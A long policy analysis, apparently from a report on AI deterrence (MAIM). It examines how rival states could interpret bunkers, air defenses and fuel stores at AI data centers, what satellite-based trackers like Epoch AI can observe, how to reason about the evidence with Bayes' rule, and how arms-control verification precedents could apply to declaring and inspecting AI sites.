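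Dispersal is the weakest evidence of intentions, since cloud companies spread out their data centers anyway. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends it as normal protection. A rival would learn more from the links between sites. Separate data centers can serve customers over ordinary connections, but they need enormous capacity between them to train one large model together. A campus split into five sites and rejoined with dedicated fiber can still train a frontier model, and is harder to knock out. Fast links are imperfect evidence too, since AWS also uses them to connect its zones.

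Observers can learn more about intent from air defense, depending on what it can shoot down. Jammers and drone interceptors protect against Iran, or against someone with a smuggled drone. They would do little against a superpower because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. A rival superpower would lose the option of a cheap, deniable drone raid but could still stop a breakout attempt. The location of air defenses can also mislead an observer. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted in the war, so a battery placed to defend the base might cover the campus too.

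Of the three measures, burial reveals the most about an owner's intent, though how much it reveals depends on the depth. A few meters of earth and concrete might be enough against drones that carry tens of kilograms of explosive. A tunnel under a mountain can be meant for much heavier weapons, such as the 13,600-kilogram bombs that the United States dropped on Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow in June 2025. An owner whose only declared enemy relies on drones has little use for a tunnel that deep. The UAE is harder to judge because Iran also has large ballistic missiles.

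What a state buries matters at least as much, since a vault of stored weights is less threatening than an underground training cluster. A state that has been attacked and wants to avoid alarming the big AI powers could therefore bury the vault, leave the training halls on the surface, and choose air defenses suited to the enemy it actually faces.

### Would the same move mean the same thing in the United States or China?

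A supporter of MAIM could reply that the UAE is weak evidence because nobody fears an Emirati breakout. The country gets its best chips from the United States, agreed to cut AI ties with China in return, and is building the campus with American companies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the Gulf states as offering energy and money to attract developers, while the United States leads in computing power and China tries to catch up. Very few countries are competing for the lead. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana.

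The UAE case shows that a peaceful owner will fortify its data centers when a third country is bombing them. No third country is bombing data centers in the United States or China, so the innocent explanation for a bunker is weaker there, and a rival should worry about it more.

One weakness of the reply is that the Emirati sites are partly American. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco are partners, so a Chinese analyst might count 5 gigawatts of dispersed and partly buried computers as American capacity that would survive a war. The UAE's fear of Iran would be real, but the United States could still use the protection.

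American sites also face some threat. Bisnow, a property news site, points out that Ukraine has hit Russian targets more than a thousand miles away and has smuggled short-range drones into Russia and launched them there. Someone could do the same near an American campus. Bisnow also quotes FPRI, a think tank that calls American data centers "perilously exposed". *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) describes AI megacampuses as future high-value targets that could change defense planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. For China, the most plausible attacker is the United States, especially since Stokes proposed that Washington consider strikes on Chinese data centers. A Chinese bunker could therefore be honest self-defense against the country that is trying to interpret it.

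A comparable American move might be to split the Abilene campus among several linked sites, surround them with missile interceptors, and put the main training cluster underground. In China, it might be to build a tunnel complex near one of the big western data center hubs, with far more power and cooling than a government archive needs. Underground computing alone would not be unusual in either country, since both already have data centers in old mines, bunkers or caves.

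It is unclear whether either government has begun anything on that scale, but the American debate has at least moved in that direction. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls keeping the computers running a national security priority, and Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that former officials and others want data center security perhaps brought closer to that of nuclear plants. This would naturally lead to guards and drone defenses, which would leave a site open to missiles.

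If the final Emirati plan keeps the training halls above ground and puts only military and government data in the mountains, it will show that protection against a third country such as Iran looks different from protection for a breakout. Saudi Arabia offers a comparison, because it lies within reach of the same Iranian weapons and its state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity. If Saudi and Emirati owners harden their sites while owners in safer countries don't, the threat explains the hardening. Defense against third countries would be a weaker explanation if the UAE kept digging for years after a settlement with Iran, or if the first gigawatt-scale bunkers appeared in the United States or China, deeper than any third country's weapons would require.

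## What outside observers can see, and how much it tells them

Rivals can learn something about an owner's plans from a bunker or a tank farm only if they can see it. Large AI sites are hard to hide, and private researchers have used public sources to find many of them and estimate their power use. Outsiders know much less about what the computers are doing or why an owner protected a site in a particular way.

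### Where the information comes from

Satellite photographs are the most useful public source. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that sharp images show fences, gates, roads, vehicles, turbines, substations and coolers. These images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are much coarser, at ten meters per pixel, but still show cleared land and new buildings.

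These images show more about construction than about operation. During construction, an analyst can see the foundations of a hall and may be able to estimate how many rows of computers it will hold. Once the site is finished, often only the cars change from one image to the next. Protection should also be more visible during construction, since a thick concrete shell is easier to recognize before the roof goes on.

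Heat shows whether a site is running, but not what its chips are working on. Data centers in use may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter on the site's power supply could usually distinguish training from serving customers, but a rival would need the owner's consent to install one.

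Building a data center also creates public records. In the United States, owners need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of buildings. But many countries publish few permits or none. Utilities publish information too, such as the Memphis utility's annotated satellite image showing the capacities of two substations that serve xAI's Colossus site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, adds that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments can share it more easily.

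Outside observers can also learn from suppliers and employees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could expose a hidden site. Orders for blast doors or drone jammers would reveal more about its protection than orders for chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that six would use satellites but only two would monitor where researchers work. Yet researchers' behavior can be revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin about it. Silence from a leading AI lab would be weaker evidence today, because companies also withhold results from competitors.

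Only spies, or inspectors the owner lets in, can learn what is happening on the network. A limit on outgoing data looks the same from above as a full air gap, but only the air gap mostly prevents a rival from interrupting a training run. Writing in AI Frontiers, Arnold thinks China can get inside information more easily than the United States can, because American labs have lax security while leading Chinese labs work closely with their government and are harder to infiltrate. The models that Chinese firms publish openly make up for some of the American disadvantage.

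### What independent trackers have found

Epoch AI's database is the best public record of AI sites. Its staff start from news reports and company announcements, then confirm each site with images and documents. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings they found to an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: large coolers outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

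By December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). The 2025 version that Koopmanschap and Barten cite covered only about 15% of frontier AI chips, so coverage has probably improved quickly.

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its coolers, and its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the computing equipment at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts, so the true figure is probably between about 120 and 240. It estimates that the site has as much computing capacity as 81,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. This figure is less certain, because Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from sales records. It is still precise enough to be useful to a government, because Epoch AI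 found that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and no plausible error would close that gap.

The method sometimes fails. Epoch AI first calculated that a Microsoft building in Wisconsin could use 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. Staff had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Amazon presumably chose the design for commercial reasons, but a state that wanted to hide a site could copy it as long as the heat remained manageable.

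Size is the main obstacle to hiding a big project. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A state that wanted to hide a gigawatt of computing would therefore need a hundred or more small sites, with fast links between them if it wanted to train one large model. It could use some of the 4.5 million frontier AI chips, out of 20.2 million worldwide, that Epoch AI has not linked to the companies that own them.

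The trackers have the most trouble determining who uses a site and for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the chips and power at a Google data center in Nebraska, but labels as speculative the suggestion that Google DeepMind uses it. AI companies often rent computers under secret agreements, so ordinary commercial secrecy already hides the facts a rival would most want to know.

Owners' statements often don't match the images, so a rival may learn little from a mismatch. The Emirati developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete, which seems to have been advertising. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished that month and that the steel was probably still incomplete in August. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but a flight over the site showed 35 by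 April 2025. xAI seems to have been in a hurry, but a Chinese analyst could have seen the extra turbines as hidden capacity for a dash. xAI started removing turbines after local complaints, and images from October 2025 showed only 12.

Intelligence agencies have spies and better satellite imagery than Epoch AI can buy, so they should know more than the public does. But better imagery mostly gives more precise answers to questions Epoch AI can already answer fairly well. It helps much less in determining the owner's purpose.

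### Candidate indicators

The table lists eight things an outsider might look for. Nobody has seen a breakout, so the entries in the last column are inferred from the commercial and military explanations for each.

| Indicator | How outsiders could learn of it | Ordinary explanation | Strength as evidence of a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence and guard layout | Sharp satellite images | Thieves, protesters | Very weak |
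| Excavation and concrete | Satellite images during construction; sensors that detect digging | A third country's missiles; reuse of an old mine | Strong in a country at peace, weak in one under attack |
| Air-defense units | Satellite images, if the units stay in place | Drones; a military base nearby | Weak for drone interceptors, stronger for defenses against a superpower's missiles |
| Fuel storage | Size of surface tanks | Power cuts, pipeline failures | Weak up to about three days, stronger at several weeks |
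| Spare cooling | Count of coolers | Maintenance, hot weather, planned growth | Very weak |
| Secrecy about ownership | Permits, company filings, journalists | Secret rental deals | Very weak |
| Customer traffic | Customers, spies, or a meter if the owner agrees | Training between product releases | Moderate if a leading lab's biggest site stops serving customers |
| Timing against chip deliveries | Sales figures, suppliers, satellite images | Owners secure a building before expensive goods arrive | Weak |

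An owner expecting missiles would want extra coolers, spaced well apart, but outsiders would struggle to identify the spares because they estimate how many chips a site has partly by counting its coolers. A site with 30% more coolers than it needs looks like a site with 30% more chips, and the difference is within Epoch AI's margin of error.

The timing of chip deliveries has a similar weakness. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale. If a large order took much longer to appear at any known site, a rival might suspect that the buyer was saving the chips for a hidden cluster. But construction delays could have the same effect, and about half of the world's AI computing is at sites that Epoch AI has not located.

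### From a sighting to a probability

Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century English clergyman, shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. The observer starts with a prior, the probability before the new evidence. The other number needed is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. The calculation is simplest in odds:

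*odds after the sighting = odds before × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a site is meant for a breakout, or odds of 1 to 9. If breakout sites are six times as likely as ordinary ones to be underground, seeing a bunker raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a 40% chance.

Counting gives the same result. Imagine 200 AI sites, 20 of them meant for a breakout. The table shows how many of each kind might have each measure. All the numbers are invented.

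| What the rival sees | Breakout sites with it (of 20) | Ordinary sites with it (of 180) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | 19 | 162 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| On-site power | 12 | 72 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Burial, in a country at peace | 12 | 18 | 6 | 40% |
| Burial, in a country under attack | 18 | 108 | 1.5 | 14% |

Almost every AI site has guards, so seeing them barely changes the odds that a site is meant for breakout. Private power plants are slightly stronger evidence, but many owners build them to avoid waiting for a grid connection. A bunker is strong evidence in a peaceful country but weak evidence in one like the United Arab Emirates, where a facility redesign followed Iranian attacks. Even in a peaceful country, most buried sites aren't meant for breakout.

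The absence of a protective measure is also evidence. In the peaceful case, 8 breakout sites and 162 ordinary ones are above ground. A rival that sees no bunker should therefore lower its estimate of the probability that a site is a breakout site from 10% to about 5%.

The answer also depends on the prior. A trusting government that starts at 1% would be at only 6% after seeing the bunker, while a suspicious one that starts at 30% would be at 72%. Both could reason correctly from the same photograph and still disagree. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026) describes a crisis simulation, which Swaine helped organize, where the American team thought it was signaling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The exercise was not about AI sites, but it suggests that an owner can't assume a rival will read a protective measure as intended.

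Misread images weaken the evidence further. Suppose analysts recognize 80% of bunkers but also report bunkers at 5% of sites that have none. They would then report a bunker at 50% of breakout sites and 12.5% of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio drops from six to four, and the chance of a breakout after a report is 31% instead of 40%.

Researchers could replace only some of these invented numbers with real ones. Trackers can count how many ordinary sites have private power or large fuel tanks. But no state is known to have attempted a breakout, so the other half of the ratio, the share of breakout sites with these features, will remain a judgment about what a state planning a breakout would want.

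### Why related indicators should not be multiplied

Under Bayes' rule, an observer can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent of one another, given the owner's purpose. Protective measures are seldom independent in this way. An owner who fears missiles may dig a bunker, buy interceptors and store fuel, all for the same reason, so once a rival has seen the bunker, the interceptors add little evidence about the owner's purpose.

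Suppose 60% of breakout sites have each of these three measures, while 10% of ordinary sites have bunkers, 15% have interceptors and 15% have weeks of fuel. The measures are then 6, 4 and 4 times as common at breakout sites. If sites of each kind adopt the measures independently, these ratios multiply to 96, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 91%, and only about one ordinary site in 440 would have all three. But if ordinary owners usually buy them together, perhaps 9% of ordinary sites and 54% of breakout sites have all three. The combined ratio is then 6, and the suspicion rises only to 40%, the same as for the bunker alone.

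An intelligence agency could easily make this error. A report listing ten alarming features of a foreign site looks much stronger than a report listing one, even if all ten follow from a single decision to prepare for drones. The analysts should ask how many ordinary owners with the first feature also have the rest.

Some observations are stronger evidence together than the product of their separate likelihood ratios would suggest. Many owners might isolate a cluster for a government customer, and many companies retire old models, but few ordinary companies would isolate their biggest cluster and stop selling their newest model in the same month.

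### False alarms and missed warnings

Arnold worries about two kinds of error in watching a rival's AI program. The first is a false positive, an alarm about something that isn't there. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. The second is a false negative, which means missing a real development, such as a powerful new model design.

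In the invented bunker example, a rival that treated every buried site in a peaceful country as a breakout site would be wrong about 18 of the 30 and would miss the 8 breakout sites above ground. If it also raised the alarm over private power plants, it would miss fewer breakout sites but accuse dozens more ordinary owners.

Arnold gives several reasons to expect such errors. Computing power, chips and data centers are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms and training data, which leave fewer visible traces. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model built at much lower cost than American ones. Progress could also be too fast to observe, or spread over too many labs to follow. A government might also spread false information to make its program look weaker than it is.

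These problems are less serious for observing protection than for observing AI progress, because digging a bunker takes much longer than improving an algorithm. But a rival watching only for protection would get no warning of a dash carried out at a lightly protected site.

Errors matter most if a government would act on them. Under the earlier rule, attacking is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance of stopping the program, L is the loss if the program goes ahead, and C is the loss from attacking. That rule assumes the rival knows the program is dangerous, so a rival that is unsure should multiply p × L by D, the chance that the site is meant for a breakout. The table assumes that the rival fears total defeat (L = 1,000), that C is 30, and that an ordinary site does the rival no harm.

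| Site | D | p | D × p × L | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above ground, country at peace | 5% | 60% | 28 | No, but only just |
| Buried, country at peace | 40% | 10% | 40 | Yes |
| Buried, country under attack | 14% | 10% | 14 | No |

In the peaceful country, the bunker provokes the attack it was meant to prevent, because it raises the rival's suspicion more than it lowers an attack's chance of success. In the country already under attack, the bunker has an innocent explanation and prevents the rival's attack. These results depend on the numbers chosen. If L were 100 instead of 1,000, the rival would not attack in any of these cases. Buried sites are therefore most dangerous when rivals already fear a sudden and total defeat and see no ordinary reason for the digging.

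Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect MAIM to improve visibility over time, as governments supplement their spying with agreed checks, such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers.

Until those checks exist, a government has to act on what it can see. Arnold points out that the AI tools for inspection have not been built and may arrive only after the critical advances. In the meantime, MAIM relies on spies, and facility owners will try to keep them out because some may be thieves.

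### Which indicators distinguish the two kinds of site

A few indicators are visible from outside and hard to explain commercially. The strongest is a deep bunker for a very large training cluster in a country that no third country is attacking. Several weeks of stored fuel is also informative if the site has a good grid connection and the owner has tested running it without grid power. Defenses against ballistic or hypersonic missiles are informative too if the site is far from any military base.

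The other useful indicator is a leading lab isolating its largest cluster at about the time it stops selling its newest model. The lab might have done this only because it found the model unsafe to sell. The change could also happen within weeks, so it gives less warning than a bunker.

Guards, fences, gas turbines, spare coolers, secret tenants and exaggerated announcements give a rival almost no evidence of whether an owner is preparing for a breakout, because ordinary owners have them too. The same is true of dispersal across several sites, unless fast links join them.

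Trackers could test parts of this list now. Epoch AI already records generators and cooling equipment. If it also recorded large fuel tanks, earthworks and air defenses, it could show how common each is at sites run by companies with no prospect of leading in AI. Researchers could also give analysts images and permits for military, government and commercial data centers whose purposes are known, and ask them to sort the sites by purpose. If the analysts did little better than chance, a rival should put little weight on its own satellite images as evidence of intent.

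## Declaring and inspecting protection with tools from arms control

Satellite images can show a rival that an owner is digging, but not why. The owner could explain in a declaration, a formal statement to other states of what a site is and how its owner protects it. But a government planning a breakout would be willing to sign a false one, so a declaration reassures rivals only as far as they can check it. Governments spent decades on the same problem with tanks, missiles and radars. Many of their agreements have since broken down, but the agreements' rules and failures are a good guide to which checks might work at an AI site.

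### Three agreements on armies in Europe

The Vienna Document of 1990 is meant to hinder surprise attacks by making armies more visible. It covers the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and the United States. Every year the members exchange figures on the size and structure of their forces. They announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead, invite observers to the biggest ones, and let other members inspect areas and visit units to check the figures. NATO's *Conventional arms control* reports thousands of such inspections and visits.

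The rules have a gap, because a government doesn't have to give advance notice of an exercise that it springs on its own troops. Russia held huge "snap" exercises under this exception, according to EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning, a training course. Members can also ask each other to explain unusual troop movements. *Vienna Document*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that Ukraine asked Russia for an explanation in 2021, when Russian forces were gathering near its border, and that Russia stayed away from the meeting. In January 2022 Russia refused a Latvian inspection.

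Russia cited the pandemic when it suspended its part in the document that month, and it stopped cooperating for good after invading Ukraine, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). A year later it withheld its yearly figures while insisting that it had not renounced its obligations, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. The document remains politically binding on all 57 members, and most of the others still carry it out, but Russia has blocked any update since 2016. In hindsight the refusals were a warning, but the pandemic was a believable excuse at the time, and the document did not require Russia to offer another way of checking.

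The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), also from 1990, capped the number of tanks, armored vehicles, artillery pieces, attack helicopters and combat aircraft of 30 states. NATO says the treaty led to the destruction of over 100,000 of these weapons and to almost 6,000 inspections. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites estimates of 50,000 to somewhat more than 70,000 weapons destroyed, depending on the period.

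The treaty's inspection rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, gave inspectors a lot of access within fixed limits. After the reductions, the number of inspections each state had to accept per year equaled 15% of its declared units and depots. Inspectors could stay at a declared site for up to 48 hours and could ask to search any other area of up to 65 square kilometers for a day. The inspected state could delay, limit or refuse access to anything it called a "sensitive point".

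Some vehicles looked like troop carriers but did other jobs. *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, part of a British law that reproduces the CFE treaty's inspection rules, describes how inspectors could have the hatches opened and look in from outside to confirm that an infantry squad could not fit, while the crew kept sensitive equipment covered. Inspectors could check the one feature relevant to the treaty and learn little else. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. The NATO members and the six remaining parties then suspended the treaty, so nobody carries out its inspections now.

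The Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, lets members fly unarmed planes with cameras over each other's territory, and they have made more than 1,500 flights. The Fulcrum, an American news site, explains that members had to certify every sensor, and that images could show detail no finer than 30 centimeters, so the host knew what its visitors could see. The United States accused Russia of blocking flights over Kaliningrad, among other violations, and left in 2020. Russia left the next year. The treaty's commission still meets every month, according to the OSCE's *Key documents*, so the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences slightly overstates the case when it counts the treaty as gone.

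Overflights would add little at an AI site, because anyone can buy satellite images of similar quality. Unlike spy satellites, though, Open Skies produced pictures that both governments accepted as genuine and could discuss openly. Two governments could get the same benefit by agreeing on a commercial supplier and sharing its images of each declared site.

### Silo shelters, bombers and a radar in Siberia

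The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers without providing for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it succeeded where similar talks had failed in 1964 because satellites had become good enough to count silos. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to use "deliberate concealment measures" that hindered them. Neither side had to change its current construction practices.

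The United States was soon strengthening its Minuteman missile silos under large shelters, and the Soviet Union complained that it could no longer see the work beneath them. American officials replied that the shelters kept out bad weather and that builders had used such covers since the early 1960s. Both sides could cite the text, since the shelters did block the view but the Americans could say that was not their purpose. In 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half. The SALT II treaty of 1979 then banned any shelter over a silo that impeded verification, whatever the builder's motive.

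AI sites have the same problem, since builders everywhere put tents over fresh concrete and Meta has built whole computing halls out of fabric. A rule against deliberate concealment would lead to disputes about motives that nobody could settle from a photograph. A rule about what must be visible to satellites would avoid those disputes.

SALT II also had to distinguish aircraft that looked alike but did different jobs. It relied on "functionally related observable differences", which are visible features that determine what an aircraft can do. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker planes based on a bomber, and it promised to alter them so that observers could see they were unable to carry out a bomber's mission. By contrast, the United States put a rounded fairing on the wings of B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles. The fairing helped Soviet analysts count these bombers but didn't determine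 what they could carry, so cheating by leaving it off would be much easier than bombing from a plane with no bomb bay. The United States never ratified SALT II and stopped observing its limits in 1986.

Cooling is probably the best functional difference for AI sites. An owner might declare that a bunker holds only backup copies of model weights. If its coolers can remove only 5 megawatts of heat, it can't run a gigawatt training cluster, and the owner couldn't increase the cooling 200-fold without outsiders noticing.

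The Krasnoyarsk radar is the best-known case in which a building's location indicated its use. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defense. The negotiators limited radars because they took years to build, while interceptors could be added more quickly.

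In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and facing northeast across Siberia. Soviet officials said it would track satellites, but its location, direction and design all suited early warning of missile attack. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

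The radar's position was strong evidence of a violation because the treaty had already specified where such radars could stand, but it was much weaker evidence of a plan for nationwide defense. The Soviet Union seems to have picked the site largely because building on the frozen northern coast would have cost more. Similarly, a bunker for a big training cluster that was far deeper than needed to withstand the declared enemy's weapons could show that its owner had broken an agreed rule without showing that it planned a breakout. The Soviet Union also took six years to admit the violation, and a similar delay would be too long if a breakout takes months.

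### Openness that reassures can also expose

When a state lets a rival check its compliance, the rival also learns other things. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, and it underlies the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe. If no level of openness both exposes cheating and keeps the inspected state safe, the two states make no deal, even when both would prefer one to an arms race.

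Coe and Vaynman derive the openness a deal needs from what a cheat stands to gain. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, a state keeps to the deal if

*(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k*

Here λ is the chance that one round of cheating succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a round that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is the cheater's gain from succeeding rather than being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss of the deal's benefits, since successful cheating is also revealed, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

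Suppose S is 30, G is 100 and k is 5. The level of detection needed then depends on how quickly cheating works. The table compares that level with the level satellites can already achieve and the highest level the inspected state could safely allow. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | λ | Detection needed | Satellites alone | Safe limit with inspectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cheating, good satellite view | 20% | 38% | 50% | 60% | Deal without inspectors |
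| Slow cheating, poor satellite view | 20% | 38% | 10% | 60% | Deal with inspectors |
| Slow cheating, inspections expose targets | 20% | 38% | 10% | 30% | No deal |
| Fast cheating | 30% | 76% | 10% | 60% | No deal |

Digging a bunker resembles the first case and disconnecting a network resembles the last. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing useful for war, some level of openness would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. That is encouraging for AI, where the temptation may be enormous. But the result assumes that a deal ended by cheating would leave the other side no worse off than having had no deal, and a government that had left its sites exposed for the deal would be worse off.

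The interwar naval treaties worked without inspectors because spies could easily count battleships in a dockyard. Britain opposed the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have needed, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty did not want to reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI lab could oppose inspections for the same reason. If its security is only good enough to stop criminals, a visit would show a rival intelligence service how easy the lab is to steal from.

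Outsiders can misread a refusal to be inspected, as they did with Iraq under Saddam Hussein. Saddam had suspended his weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The office that had hidden the programs also ran his personal security, and his palaces were his homes as well as possible hiding places. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman think Saddam would have had no reason to refuse inspections that put only his weapons at risk.

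### Managed access

Negotiators have found ways to ease this trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", but eventually realized that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required much less. The United States concentrated on one Soviet missile factory and devised a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving it without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a related device that inspectors used to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside, by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Vaynman and Volpe add that the INF inspections ended after a fixed period, which limited how much either side could learn about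 the other's bases.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most developed rules for protecting secrets during an inspection. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspected state can't simply refuse, but it can limit what inspectors see under rules the convention calls "managed access". It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off its computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned substances are present, and have inspectors enter a set number of buildings chosen at random instead of all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden is happening at the site.

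The Vienna Document lacked that last duty when Russia cited the pandemic. However, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how a government with something to hide would handle managed access during one.

### A sample declaration for one AI site

No government is known to have issued a declaration of this kind for an AI site. The sample below adapts the older rules to a 1-gigawatt campus that trains frontier models, using illustrative figures. It lists each protection under the threat it is meant to stop, so that a rival can compare the two.

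| Part | What the owner declares | How a rival could check | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft protection | Guards, vetting, and a hardware limit of 1 megabit per second on outgoing data | Visitors time a harmless test file as it leaves | Staff names, shift patterns, software settings |
| Sabotage protection | Controls on incoming data and parts; 30 days' notice before disconnecting the training cluster | Visitors see whether anyone has built staging rooms for working offline | Network layout, suppliers |
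| Strike protection | The country or group feared, the depth of any burial, the type of air defense | Satellite images; visits | Position and readiness of mobile launchers |
| Power | Fuel for no more than 72 hours at full load | Visitors measure the tanks | How much fuel is in them |
| Excavation | 12 months' notice of any digging below 10 meters; under attack, notice within 48 hours of starting | Satellite images | Final interior layout |
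| Construction | Foundations and any thick walls or roofs stay uncovered for 30 days | Satellite images | Everything installed later |
| Visits | Two a year, up to 48 hours each, one of them at a week's notice | Escorted team chooses among agreed areas | Screens, chips, weights and code |

At 1 megabit per second, a 100-megabyte test file should take more than 13 minutes to leave. The test covers only one connection on one day, and visitors couldn't be sure that the site had no other link, so this is among the weaker checks in the table.

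The 48-hour rule for emergencies closes the loophole that Russia used for its snap exercises. An owner under attack could start digging at once but would still have to declare the work. The United Arab Emirates could have followed this rule after the Iranian strikes without leaving its campus exposed.

The period is 30 days because clouds can block satellite photographs. If one day in ten is clear enough to photograph the site, the chance of at least one clear day is 1 − 0.9^14, or about 77%, in two weeks and about 96% in 30 days. Clear and cloudy days tend to cluster, so the true chances are lower, but a rival could also use radar satellites, which can image through cloud. A weather tent would be allowed if it covered only part of a foundation at a time.

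Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states can't verify limits on a technology, they may do better with limits on behavior. Most of the sample follows that advice. It restricts what owners do in the open, such as digging without notice, covering their concrete, or storing a month's fuel, but does not limit what they train. As Vaynman and Volpe point out, the drawback is that other states can respond only after a violation. The notice period for excavation partly makes up for this, because digging begins long before the bunker can protect anything.

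### If the declaring state cheats

A government might sign the declaration and plan a dash anyway. It couldn't dig a big bunker or build ten extra fuel tanks at the declared site without satellites picking it up. But it could dig somewhere it has not declared, so the rival also needs the right to inspect other places. The CFE rules let inspectors choose an area of 65 square kilometers, which would cover the 26 square kilometers of the original Emirati campus.

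Random visits would catch little because there would be too few of them. If a state declares 20 sites and accepts visits to 15% of them a year, as under the CFE treaty, it receives three visits a year. A bunker that takes four and a half years to build would have about a 52% chance of being visited during construction. Inspectors would do much better by using satellite images to choose which sites to visit.

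The government could prepare openly and invent a reason for doing so. For example, it might declare a threat from a neighbor's drones and bury the cluster. The declaration would then be useful because it has to name the threat and the depth. A tunnel far deeper than protection against drones requires would contradict the stated reason, just as the direction of the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the Soviet Union's stated purpose for it.

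It could also stop cooperating shortly before it acts, as Russia did. How much the rival learns from this depends on what the rival asked to see. We can illustrate this with the 10% suspicion from earlier examples, again using invented numbers.

| Request refused | Breakout states that would refuse | Peaceful states that would refuse | Chance of a breakout after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the computing halls | 95% | 70% | 13% |
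| Measure the fuel tanks and look at the earthworks | 80% | 10% | 47% |

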